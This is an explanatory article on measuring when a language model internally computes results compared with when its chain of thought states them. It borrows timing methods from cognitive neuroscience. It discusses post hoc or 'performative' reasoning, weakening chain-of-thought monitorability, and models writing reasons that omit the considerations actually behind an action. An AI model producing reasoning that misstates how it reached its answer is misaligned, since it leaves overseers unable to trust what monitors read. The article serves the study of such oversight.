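# Timing Internal Computation Against Written Chain-of-Thought Steps as a Test of Faithfulness

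## What it means to time a language model's reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Timing a model's reasoning means finding when a result first appears in the model's internal activity and comparing that with where the result appears in the chain of thought. Researchers do this because the text alone doesn't show whether the model computes each result as it writes it or computes the answer first and writes the reasoning afterwards.

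### Depth and position

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each token position, and further arithmetic then transforms the result. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output layer converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Writing a 500-token chain of thought takes 500 such rounds.

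Nearly all current language models use this design, called the transformer. Each computation in a transformer has two coordinates, depth and position. Depth is the layer where the computation happens as the model processes a single token, and position is that token's place in the text.

A language model can carry out several reasoning steps in its layers without writing anything in between. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this. For example, to work out which country the author of *Hamlet* came from, a model has to identify Shakespeare and then connect him to England. In experiments by Biran and colleagues that the survey covers, early layers identified the linking name (here, Shakespeare) and later layers used it to finish the inference. Many wrong answers occurred because the first step finished in too late a layer, and rerunning the computation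 from the late result could correct them. On some questions, models skip these steps and go straight from the subject to the answer by a memorised association, so the linking name never appears in the hidden states.

However, the number of layers limits how many serial steps a model can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal showed on theoretical grounds that a standard transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve inherently serial problems whose computation grows with the size of the input, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

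A model can get around this limit by writing, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. A result that took every layer to compute re-enters at the first layer and can go through all of them again. Attention also lets the model use hidden states from earlier tokens, including results it hasn't put into words. But a layer's output can only reach higher layers this way, so what layer 20 produces at one token is available to later tokens only from layer 21 up.

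The chain of thought is both a report for the reader and a working memory for the model. Cabannes and colleagues, also in the survey, found attention units that pick up the written words "Step 4" when the model produces "Step 5", so the model is clearly using its own text in that case. It may not always do so, since it can also carry results forward in hidden states.

The amount of work that models can do without writing out their reasoning has grown quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeds about half the time without written reasoning on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The same group's earlier median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better text prediction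 and some architecture changes improve this ability. One such change is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times per token. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites a press report that Astra is one. If so, its layer count understates how many steps fit into one token. Some researchers expect future models to reason entirely in hidden states, though the experts interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), disagree about this. A model that did so would leave no written steps to compare its internal computation with.

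### Faithful, useful, correct, monitorable

Developers train reasoning models to write a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the method as reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and strengthens whatever scored well. *Reasoning Theater*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, concludes that if training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, the text only has to be useful to the model. That reward does not depend on whether the text describes the model's computation.

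A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is post hoc if the model wrote it after the answer was fixed internally and that answer determined the model's final answer. The early presence of an answer doesn't by itself make the chain of thought post hoc, because the answer can still change.

Faithful text can be incorrect. Suppose a model has to add 14, 9 and 6. If it writes that 14 + 9 = 22 and then uses that 22 to get 28, the text is faithful even though the arithmetic is wrong. If it instead computes 29 in its hidden states in one step and then writes out two correct sums, the text is unfaithful, because the model didn't use those sums to get the answer. Checking the arithmetic therefore doesn't show whether the text is faithful.

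Usefulness is a separate property, the improvement in a model's answers when it writes a chain of thought. Text can help without describing the model's reasoning, because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. The settings where a chain of thought helped most tended to be those where the timing of the written and internal answers differed most. This correlation across settings doesn't establish that helpful text is unfaithful, but it does make usefulness poor evidence of faithfulness.

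By monitorability, OpenAI means how well an observer can work out specific things about a model's behaviour, for instance whether it will cause harm. Measuring it requires no theory of what happens inside the model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, has a second model read the reasoning and multiplies the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, while one that flags everything scores zero. A chain of thought can score well and still misstate how the model got its answer, as long as it includes the details the monitor needs.

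At the end of 2026, this subject matters in practice because of monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, presented readable reasoning as a unique opportunity for AI safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), describes the now common practice of having one language model review another's actions, chain of thought or both. It has become less clear how far this practice can be trusted. In March 2026 OpenAI still called its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By September its system card reported that Astra was less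 monitorable than its predecessor and better able to control its own chain of thought, and in November OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they scale. AISI has tracked the properties that monitoring relies on in its tests of unreleased models, and Taylor and colleagues find many of them "weakening, some faster than we anticipated". If a model settles on an action first and writes its reasons afterwards, the text that the monitor reads may leave out the considerations that led to the action.

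### Onset, written position and lead

The sum 14 + 9 + 6 shows how the measurement works. Suppose the model writes the two steps below and each number is a single token. A readout is any procedure that estimates a result from the model's hidden states or probabilities. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Position | Token | Readout's probability for 23 | Readout's probability for 29 |
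|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | + | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 4 | = | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 23 | (written) | 0.35 |
| 6 | . | | 0.62 |
| 7 | 23 | | 0.70 |
| 8 | + | | 0.74 |
| 9 | 6 | | 0.88 |
| 10 | = | | 0.97 |
| 11 | 29 | | (written) |

The onset of a result is the first position at which the readout recovers it above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the onset of 29 is position 6. Its written position, where the text first states it, is 11. The lead is the written position minus the onset, here 5 tokens. For 23 the lead is a single token, and that much comes with the machinery: the model chooses token 5 from its hidden state at token 4, so it must have 23 available there in order to write it. Only longer leads are informative, and what they say about faithfulness needs an argument of its own. (By position 6 the model has already written 23, and may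 well have used it.)

An onset can also come before the chain of thought begins. The question contains all three numbers, so a capable model could have computed the total by the question's last token. If that token is position 0, the lead would be 11.

Researchers choose the threshold, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the onset of 29 to position 5 and increases the lead to 6. Li and colleagues used 0.3, and report that their measure of agreement between text and internal answer stayed stable for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. They count in reasoning steps instead of tokens, which makes the lead coarser and dependent on how the text is split. Their automatic splitter scored 0.87 on hand-annotated traces using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

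Onset also differs from commitment, the point after which the readout of the final answer no longer changes. If the readout in the table had changed to 28 at position 8 and returned to 29 at position 9, onset would still be at 6, but commitment would be at 9.

### Reading a result out of the model

Everything above depends on the readout, and the common ones fail in different ways.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given result from hidden states. They run the model on many questions, store the hidden states, label each with the result in question, and fit the classifier to predict the label. In its simplest form it computes

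$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The design of the probe can decide the outcome. Goodfire trained probes to predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from partway through its reasoning. Simple probes that read one token's hidden state got no higher than 31.85%, where guessing gives 25%. Probes that pooled information from the tokens so far averaged 87.98% on a general-knowledge test. A late onset may therefore reflect a weak probe. A very powerful probe raises the opposite worry, that it does some of the work itself: given hidden states that hold 23 and 6 separately, it could learn to add them.

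The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and passes it straight through the model's own output layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_t^{(\ell)})\big).$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts hidden states into token scores. The result shows which token ranks highest at that layer. Li and colleagues apply this readout at the end of every reasoning step and record the probability of the correct answer. On questions the model gets wrong, they are therefore tracking an answer the model may never give. They analyse right and wrong answers separately, but they do so to avoid confusing the timing measure with task difficulty.

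Middle layers may also hold a result in a form that the output layer cannot decode, and the logit lens would then miss it. Li and colleagues checked for this with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate run of the model and has the model put its content into words. The two methods agreed on about three-quarters of steps. The logit lens alone found the answer in almost none of the disagreements, which suggests that it tends to date results too late.

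In forced answering, researchers cut the chain of thought off partway, insert a prompt requiring an immediate answer, and record the model's reply, without examining its hidden states. Repeating this at many cut-off points shows how the answer changes over time. This has the advantage of getting the answer directly from the model, without a classifier. However, the model also processes the inserted prompt and may compute the answer only then. The method therefore measures when the model could first answer if prompted, which can be earlier than when it computes the answer internally during its normal reasoning.

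A timing test also has to track which answer the text suggests, since a chain of thought can hint at an answer well before stating it. Goodfire gave another language model the reasoning up to each cut-off point and asked which answer the first model was leaning towards. The reasoning is called performative where probes or forced answering predict the final answer more accurately than this second model does. Goodfire uses the word to describe that mismatch, without accusing the first model of deception.

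## How cognitive neuroscience times the stages of thought

Psychologists timed the steps of human thought long before anyone could record brain activity. Researchers who time language models have borrowed some of the psychologists' tools, and can also borrow their standards for deciding whether a supposed step is real. Psychologists divide thought into processing stages, each a stretch of time during which the brain carries out one operation.

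### Reaction times

In 1868 Franciscus Donders timed people on tasks that differed by one mental step, as Posner (2005) recounts in *Timing the Brain*. In the simplest task, people gave a fixed response to a stimulus that never varied. In a harder one, they gave that response to only one of two stimuli, so they also had to tell the stimuli apart. In the hardest, each stimulus had its own response, so they also had to choose a response. Donders estimated how long each added step took by subtracting the time for the task without it. If the three tasks took 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds (invented figures), telling the stimuli apart would take 40 ms and choosing a response 50 ms.

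The subtraction is only right if the added step leaves all the others unchanged, and it may not. People who know they will have to choose might look at the stimulus more carefully, for instance. Sternberg (1969), in *The discovery of processing stages*, proposed the additive-factor method, which keeps the task the same and makes parts of it harder. Suppose the task consists of stage A, whose duration depends on factor $F$, followed by stage B, whose duration depends on factor $G$. The reaction time is then

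$$RT(F, G) = T_A(F) + T_B(G).$$

Making $F$ harder adds the same number of milliseconds at every level of $G$. If the extra time depends on $G$ instead, the factors interact, and researchers usually conclude that they share at least one stage.

Posner describes an experiment by Dehaene in which people judged whether a number was above or below five. Dehaene made the number slower to read by spelling it out, slower to compare by picking one close to five, and slower to answer by assigning the response to the non-dominant hand. Each change added its own delay, and the total delay was the sum of these.

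Results for word-pair memory are less tidy. Anderson, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, analysed an experiment in which 20 people memorised pairs of words and then judged whether they had studied two given words together. Some words belonged to two studied pairs instead of one, which makes remembering harder. Some test pairs had been studied, and others combined words from different studied pairs. The table compares the mean reaction times, in milliseconds, with invented ones for the number task.

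| Task | Test item | Easier level | Harder level | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number task (invented): far from five or close to it | Numeral | 400 | 440 | 40 |
| | Spelled-out number | 470 | 510 | 40 |
| Word pairs (Anderson and colleagues): words from one pair or from two | Genuine pair | 994 | 1,189 | 195 |
| | Recombined pair | 1,061 | 1,342 | 281 |

A number close to five slows responses by 40 ms in either notation, so the effects of closeness and notation are additive. Words that belong to two pairs slow responses by 195 ms when the test pair is genuine and 281 ms when it is recombined, so these effects interact. By Sternberg's reasoning, the two memory factors should share a stage.

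The method rests on a more general test of whether two processes are distinct. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001), Sternberg counts two processes as separate modules if each can be changed without changing the other. The evidence is selective influence, in which one factor changes only the first process and another changes only the second. Reaction time is awkward for this test because it lumps all the stages together, so the researcher also has to assume a rule for how they combine. A separate measure of each stage would let the researcher check for selective influence directly.

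Additive effects on mean reaction time are good evidence for distinct processes, but weaker evidence that those processes run strictly one after another. In cascade models, each process passes on partial results before it finishes, and these models can produce additive effects too. Sternberg (2013) grants this in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, but points out that every such model so far still contains distinct processes that the factors influence selectively.

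That commentary was a reply to Stafford and Gurney, who claimed that a single process could produce additive effects in the Stroop task, where people name the colour in which a colour word appears. Sternberg checked their simulation. If the effects were additive, a conflicting word would add the same amount of time, compared with a neutral one, at all five levels of colour saturation. The added times were 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47, in arbitrary units.

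He also warns against confusing stages with places. A reader may identify a letter, see the rest of the word and then revise the letter, so the same letter-perception mechanism works in two different stages. Other processes run in parallel. Schweickert (1978), in *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method*, adapted the method to these cases with the arithmetic that planners use to schedule projects. If the next step has to wait for two parallel processes, slowing the shorter one doesn't delay that step until the shorter one becomes the longer. This produces interactions of a simple form, which researchers can use to work out part of the schedule.

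### Decoding over time

Reaction times give one number per trial. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, give readings from many sensors every few milliseconds. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, explain how to use these readings to time mental contents. Researchers train a separate classifier on each slice of time to distinguish, say, trials in which a sound repeated from trials in which it changed. They then plot the classifiers' performance against time. The classifiers play the same role as probes in a language model, and the moment the curve rises above chance corresponds to the onset of a result in the model.

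In a simple response task, King, Dehaene and their co-workers decoded, in order, where the stimulus was, which response it called for, which response the person made, and whether the brain had detected an error. The classifiers could tell the required response from the actual one because the two differ on error trials.

A decoding curve shows when information is readable, but one long period of readability can come from different processes. In *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, participants saw a cue indicating which task to perform, then an object, and the task was decodable at several points in the trial. The signal could be a visual memory of the cue, an abstract representation of the rule, or the participant's emerging choice.

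King and Dehaene's temporal generalization method narrows this down. Researchers train a classifier at time $t$ and test it at every other time $t'$, which gives a square matrix:

$$G(t, t') = \text{performance at } t' \text{ of the classifier trained at } t.$$

If a classifier trained at 100 ms also works at 400 ms, the activity pattern it relies on is present at both times. King and Dehaene recommend measuring performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random trial of one kind above a random trial of the other, which is 0.5 at chance. They test classifiers only on trials held out from training, even when the training and test times differ.

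The next table shows one row of the matrix, for a classifier trained at 100 ms, in three invented cases. In all three, a classifier trained and tested at the same moment would score about 0.80 throughout, so the ordinary decoding curves would look the same.

| Matrix pattern | Tested at 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A chain of different activity patterns |
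| Square | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | One pattern that persists |
| Late reactivation | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.68 | An early pattern that returns |

All three patterns appear in real recordings. King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014), in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes*, played people sequences of five sounds. When the last sound broke the local pattern, a series of short-lived activity patterns followed, and the matrix was diagonal. When the sequence as a whole was unexpected, the brain entered a state that lasted for several hundred milliseconds, and the matrix was square. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* reports a case of partial reactivation. Object identity was easiest to decode at around 120 ms and again at around 200 ms. Classifiers did not transfer between these peaks, but they did transfer to some extent from the first peak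 to the period between 350 and 500 ms.

Researchers can also train classifiers in one experimental condition and test them in another. If a stage happens earlier in the second condition, the classifier trained on that stage succeeds at the earlier time, off the diagonal. King and Dehaene expect this method to reveal reordered or accelerated processing, and they cite recordings from rats to show that such processing occurs. Certain cells in the rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place. While a rat is looking for a goal, these cells can fire in rapid sequence for a route that it then takes, so researchers can decode the path before the rat walks it.

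### Finding stages without marked boundaries

Decoding at fixed times assumes that every trial follows roughly the same schedule. King and Dehaene's simulations show that variation in when activity starts smears the matrix in both directions. The problem is worse when a task takes 9 seconds on one trial and 30 on another, because at any given second some people will still be reading while others are calculating.

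The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that separately divides each trial into stages. It combines pattern analysis with a hidden semi-Markov model, which describes a system that moves through a series of unobserved states and stays in each for a variable length of time. Fincham, Lee and Anderson (2019), in *Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states*, described the version for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Their scanner imaged the whole brain every two seconds.

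They begin by correcting for the delay in the blood's response and compressing each scan. Principal component analysis reduces 47,315 small volumes of brain to 20 numbers that capture about half of the variation. Each stage $i$ has a brain signature $M_i$, which consists of an average value $\mu_{ik}$ for each of these 20 components. The model treats a scan taken during that stage as the signature plus noise, so the probability of the values $f_{jk}$ in scan $j$ is

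$$P(F_j \mid M_i) = \prod_{k=1}^{20} \mathrm{Normal}(f_{jk};\, \mu_{ik}, 1).$$

Each stage also has a distribution of durations, a gamma distribution with a long right tail like that of most reaction times. The probability that stage $i$ lasts $m$ scans is

$$g_i(m) = \int_{2m-1}^{2m+1} \mathrm{Gamma}(t;\, v_i, a_i)\, dt,$$

where $v_i$ and $a_i$ set the shape and scale of the curve. A duration below one second rounds to zero scans, and the trial skips that stage.

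The model calculates the probability of any division of a trial into stages by multiplying the probabilities of the stage durations by the probabilities of the scans under the stages they fall in. A trial of 14 scans can be divided into four stages of at least one scan each in 286 ways, and the model adds up the probabilities of all these divisions instead of using only one.

The signatures and durations are unknown at first, so the program starts from neutral values. It calculates the probability of each division, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the signatures and durations, and repeats both steps until the values settle. The result is a probability for every stage at every scan. If the probabilities of one stage on successive scans are 1, 1 and 0.5, they sum to 2.5 scans, so at 2 seconds per scan the stage's estimated duration is 5 seconds.

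The researchers choose the number of stages separately. Adding stages always improves a model's fit to the data it was fitted to, so they fit each version to all participants but one and test how well it predicts the remaining participant's data. They accept an extra stage only if it improves the prediction for significantly more participants than expected by chance.

Fincham and colleagues checked the method on a task with known boundaries. Twenty people studied an arithmetic rule, watched a stream of letters for repeats, solved a problem, keyed in the answer and watched letters again. A six-stage model, given no information about when these five phases began, placed the four boundaries between them with a typical error of 0.59 seconds, well under the length of a scan. Its estimates also tracked how phase length varied from trial to trial. But cross-validation selected 12 stages. Some of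 the extra stages may be real, since studying a rule surely involves more than one operation. However, cross-validation also sometimes selected too many stages in simulations where the researchers knew the true number, so the method is evidently better at locating boundaries than at counting stages.

The best-known application is to mental arithmetic. Anderson, Pyke and Fincham (2016), in *Hidden Stages of Cognition Revealed in Patterns of Brain Activation*, found four stages, which they called encoding, planning, solving and responding. According to *Watching the Brain Do Math*, a Carnegie Mellon press release (Rea, 2016), 80 people practised strategies for an unfamiliar type of problem and then solved new problems in the scanner. An observer could not have seen when someone stopped planning and started to calculate. Four problems all took 14 seconds, but the time spent in each stage differed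 quite a lot between them, which the total times alone could not have shown.

The names of the stages were interpretations, which the researchers tested through selective influence. Planning took longer when the method of solution was less obvious, solving took longer when the answer required more calculations, and responding took longer when the answer was harder to key in. For example, Pyke and Thomson, in *Can a Model of Mental Math Problem Solving Be Applied to Cyber...*, report that planning was shorter on problems like those in training and that the length of the responding stage depended on whether the answer had one digit or several. If the model had cut every trial into four fixed proportions, a harder problem would have lengthened all four stages. Instead, different changes lengthened different stages, which is the strongest evidence that the boundaries correspond to something real.

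Anderson and Fincham (2014), in *Extending problem-solving procedures through reflection*, had already found the same four stages in 75 people, with an encoding stage that did not vary with the type of problem. But Anderson, Lee and Fincham (2014), in *Discovering the structure of mathematical problem solving*, found five stages in a related study. All of these models assume that the stages come in a fixed order. If someone went back to planning halfway through a calculation, or planned and calculated at once, the model would still return the stages in that order. Anderson's remark in the press release that "we can tell what they are thinking each second" overstates the method, because the scans came every two seconds and identified only the kind of stage, not the specific thought.

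EEG allows much finer timing. For the word-pair experiment, Anderson and colleagues assumed that each new stage starts with a brief peak in voltage across the scalp, which they modelled as a 50 ms bump, followed by a flat period of variable length. Five bumps can be arranged in about 31 million ways in a 1.04-second trial, and the program sums over all of them efficiently. When tested on participants left out of the fitting, a model with five bumps (six stages) predicted the data better than any model with fewer bumps for 17 of the 20. A sixth bump improved prediction for 15 participants, but the researchers rejected it, partly because a theoretical model of the task with five bumps did even better.

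The EEG result also supports Sternberg's reasoning about the reaction times. These had shown an 86 ms interaction between two factors: whether the words had appeared in one studied pair or two, and whether the test pair was genuine or recombined. The interaction suggested that both factors affected a shared stage. In the EEG analysis, both affected the duration of the fourth stage, which the researchers interpret as memory retrieval.

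### Timing the brain against reports and typed text

Anderson, Pyke and Fincham did not simply ask people how they solved the problems, since verbal reports have weaknesses. Pyke and Thomson explain that people have imperfect access to their own thinking, that talking while working can change how they work, and that reports given afterwards depend on memory. These old worries resemble the doubts about a model's chain of thought.

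*A Hidden Semi-Markov Model Classifier for Strategy Detection in Multiplication Problem Solving* (Groeneweg, Archambeau and Van Maanen, 2021) directly compared stages of thought with people's reports of how they reached an answer. The researchers used EEG recordings from 42 students, who saw a multiplication such as 6 × 4, then a proposed answer, and judged whether it was right. After each response, the students reported whether they had remembered or calculated the answer. The researchers fitted stage models to the trials of most participants and tested the models on 11 others.

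Remembered answers produced a consistent pattern of three stages. Calculated answers did not produce a consistent number of stages, perhaps because people calculate in different ways. One person may get 6 × 4 by subtracting 6 from 30, and another by adding up sixes. The researchers therefore used only the three-stage model, and measured how well its fit to a new trial predicted whether the student had reported remembering the answer. The AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.65, which is better than chance but not by much. Accuracy across all the test trials was 89.3%, but a classifier that always guessed "remembered" would have scored 88.4%, because students reported remembering on that share of the trials.

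The disagreements between the classifier and the students' self-reports are hard to interpret. Groeneweg and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports are noisy labels, so a mismatch can mean that either the student or the classifier was wrong about the strategy. They also did not compare their classifier with one based on response time alone. Calculating usually takes longer than remembering, so some of the classifier's modest success may come from that difference. The study shows that brain stages and self-reports are related, but the brain stages cannot prove that a particular self-report is wrong.

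*From Thought to Action* (Zhang, Lévy and colleagues, 2025) is a closer parallel to timing written reasoning. The researchers used MEG or EEG to record the brain activity of 35 skilled typists, who read a sentence, held it in mind for 1.5 seconds and typed it from memory. While typing, they couldn't see their text, only a small square that rotated with each keystroke. The researchers tried to decode four levels of language from the brain activity at each moment: the context so far, the current word, its syllables and its letters. To decode context, they tried to predict the hidden states of GPT-2, an early language model.

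The levels became readable in that order before people typed a word and faded in the reverse order afterwards. Information about a word was present from 1.5 seconds before its first keystroke until 1.38 seconds after its last, although typing the word took only 0.8 seconds. Up to five successive letters were readable at once. Spelling may account for some of that overlap, because neighbouring letters partly predict one another in any language.

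Zhang and colleagues also computed generalization matrices, which were diagonal at every level. Letters could be decoded for 1.1 seconds in total, but a classifier trained at the moment of the keystroke worked for only 280 ms. The brain apparently keeps the letters from interfering with one another by moving each through a series of different activity patterns. A single classifier trained at the moment of the keystroke would therefore have missed most of the lead.

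The signals were weak (letter decoding peaked 8.1 percentage points above chance), and the study could not separate letters from the finger movements used to type them. The typists had also memorised the sentence, so they knew its words long before typing them. The study is still a useful baseline. When people produce text, its content can normally be decoded from brain activity well before it reaches the page, and in this case the early activity is part of the process that produces the text.

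### Whether the brain uses what a decoder can read

Zhang and colleagues follow common practice in defining a neural representation as information that a linear decoder can recover from brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, reject the assumption behind this practice that successful decoding from a pattern of activity is strong evidence of what the pattern represents. They call this assumption the decoder's dictum. A classifier can use any difference between two sets of recordings, they argue, whether or not any other part of the brain responds to that difference. It therefore takes a further argument to show that information available to the experimenter is also available to the brain.

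King and Dehaene had already given an example of the problem. Everything we see passes through the first visual area of the cortex, so this area contains all the information needed to recognise a face, but in a tangled form that later areas have to unravel. A powerful enough classifier could identify faces from this area, which might lead a researcher to date face recognition far too early.

Their first remedy is to avoid very powerful classifiers. Linear classifiers only add up weighted signals, which is roughly what a neuron can do with its inputs, so whatever they recover is at least in a form that other neurons could use. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein don't think this is enough, and they seem right, because neurons may not read a signal even if they could.

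A better remedy is to tie the decoder to behaviour. King and Dehaene argue that a decoder should ultimately match a person's performance and fail on the same trials. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher had applied a test of this kind in 2007, in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*. They could decode the category of a shape both from early visual areas and from a later area involved in object recognition, but the patterns differed between correct and incorrect trials only in the later area.

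This is still a correlation. Posner mentions a more direct test, in which a magnetic pulse from outside the skull briefly disrupts one area at the time of a particular computation. If performance suffers, the area's activity at that time was needed. The same objection applies to studies of language models, and researchers have developed similar controls for their probes.

### Averaging backwards from the response

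In a famous but disputed 1983 experiment, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a spot move round a clock face, and to report where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. EEG showed a slow build-up of negative voltage, the readiness potential, that started about 550 ms before spontaneous movements, while the reported urge came only about 200 ms before. Libet concluded that the brain begins to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of wanting to do it. Many readers took this to mean that the conscious decision did not cause the movement.

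The readiness potential is too faint to see clearly on a single trial, so researchers line up many trials by the moment of movement and average backwards. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argue that this procedure can produce a gradual build-up even if no decision has been made that early. They model the tendency to move as a quantity $x$ that changes in small steps:

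$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}.$$

Here $I$ is a weak constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. $k$ is the rate at which $x$ leaks away, and $\xi$ is random noise of strength $c$. The person moves when $x$ crosses a threshold, but most of the time $x$ fluctuates below it.

A simpler process shows why the average rises. Suppose a counter goes up or down by one at random, and a movement happens when it first reaches 5. One step before the movement the counter must have been at 4, and two steps before, at 3. If many runs are lined up at the movement and averaged, the counter appears to climb steadily to 5, even though each step was equally likely to go up or down. The average rises because it includes only runs that happened to end in a movement.

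Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by playing clicks at unpredictable times during Libet's task and asking people to respond to each one as fast as possible. On their account, the fastest responses should occur when $x$ already happens to be near the threshold. The EEG before these responses showed a slow negative drift that began before the click, when people could not have been preparing to respond to it. If they are right, the decision to move comes when $x$ crosses the threshold, much closer to the reported urge than Libet thought.

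Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally generated preactivation of single neurons in human medial frontal cortex*, recorded from single neurons in patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Using 256 neurons, they could predict an approaching urge to move 700 ms before the time the patient reported, with more than 80% accuracy on single trials. The early signal is therefore not just a product of averaging many trials. But they too worked backwards from the reported urge, and an accumulator that has drifted close to its threshold would also allow such predictions. Both sides accept that the early activity affects when people move, but they disagree about whether it amounts to a decision.

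The same ambiguity arises when a decoder predicts which of two options someone will choose. If the counter now stops at +5 for the left hand and −5 for the right, it has an 80% chance of ending at +5 when it stands at +3. A decoder that reads the counter at that point will therefore be right 80% of the time, even though the counter can still end at −5. In the terms used for language models, the final answer has an onset at that point but no commitment. To tell onset from commitment, researchers need to follow all trials with the early signal, however they end, and count how often the outcome differs from the one the signal predicted.

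## What a time gap would show in a language model

Timing alone does not establish whether a model's written steps are faithful or post hoc. Researchers measure leads because the steps seem post hoc if the final answer is readable long before the model writes it, and faithful if each result becomes readable only as the model writes it. A small problem is enough to show why these inferences can fail.

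### Four timing patterns

A box holds 7 rows of 6 pens. Someone takes out 15 pens and shares the rest equally among 3 children. To find each child's share, the model writes 7 × 6 = 42, then 42 − 15 = 27, then 27 ÷ 3 = 9. Suppose the question ends at position 0 and the three results appear at positions 12, 24 and 36. The table gives the onset of each result, with its lead in brackets, under four accounts of what the model is doing. These are the onsets a perfect readout would show, and all the positions are illustrative.

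| Pattern | 42 (written at 12) | 27 (written at 24) | 9 (written at 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed as written | 11 (1) | 23 (1) | 35 (1) |
| One step ahead | 0 (12) | 12 (12) | 24 (12) |
| Answer first | 11 (1) | 23 (1) | 0 (36) |
| Two routes side by side | 11 (1) | 23 (1) | 0 (36), then again at 35 |

A model that computes each result as it writes it always has a lead of one token, the minimum. A model that runs one step ahead computes 27 as soon as it has written 42, before it finishes writing out the subtraction. The text then lags behind the computation, but the computation still depends on it.

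Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found something close to this on a task called Parity, which asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. They trained probes to read the final answer at every position. In a model trained on such tasks, the probes assigned the right answer a probability near 0.5, or chance, until the model had counted the last digit. The probability then jumped to 0.97, just before the model wrote its conclusion.

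In the answer-first pattern, the model gets the answer, 9, from the question in a single pass through its layers and then writes the steps. The table covers the case where the model uses a shortcut, such as recognising a familiar problem. If it instead did all three calculations in its layers, 42 and 27 would also be readable at position 0, probably at lower layers than the answer.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a design that can detect this pattern. The model must decide whether to call an external tool, and probes are used to predict its decision just before the first reasoning token, at several points between 5% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, and at the end. A probe that does as well before the first token as at the end would show that the information was there before the model wrote any reasoning.

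The last row describes a model that gets 9 directly from the question and gets it again from the written steps. Onset records only the first appearance, so this model has the same onsets as one that settles on its answer before writing the steps. When both routes give the same answer, the readout can't show which one the model used. If the direct route gave 8 instead, the readout would show 8 from position 0 and 9 from position 35, and the model's final answer would show which route determined it.

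*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a possible case of competing routes. On a set of logic puzzles, Google's open model Gemma computed a correct answer, and its later reasoning steps then interfered with that answer.

### Why a long lead does not prove post hoc reasoning

The early answer may be a guess that the model then checks in its written steps. A model could favour 9 at position 0, do the sums, and keep 9 only because the sums also give 9. As with the readiness potential, researchers therefore have to follow every run in which the readout favours 9 early, whatever the final answer. Even all these runs may not be enough to distinguish a guess that checking always confirms from an answer that was never open to revision, because the model keeps its early answer in both cases.

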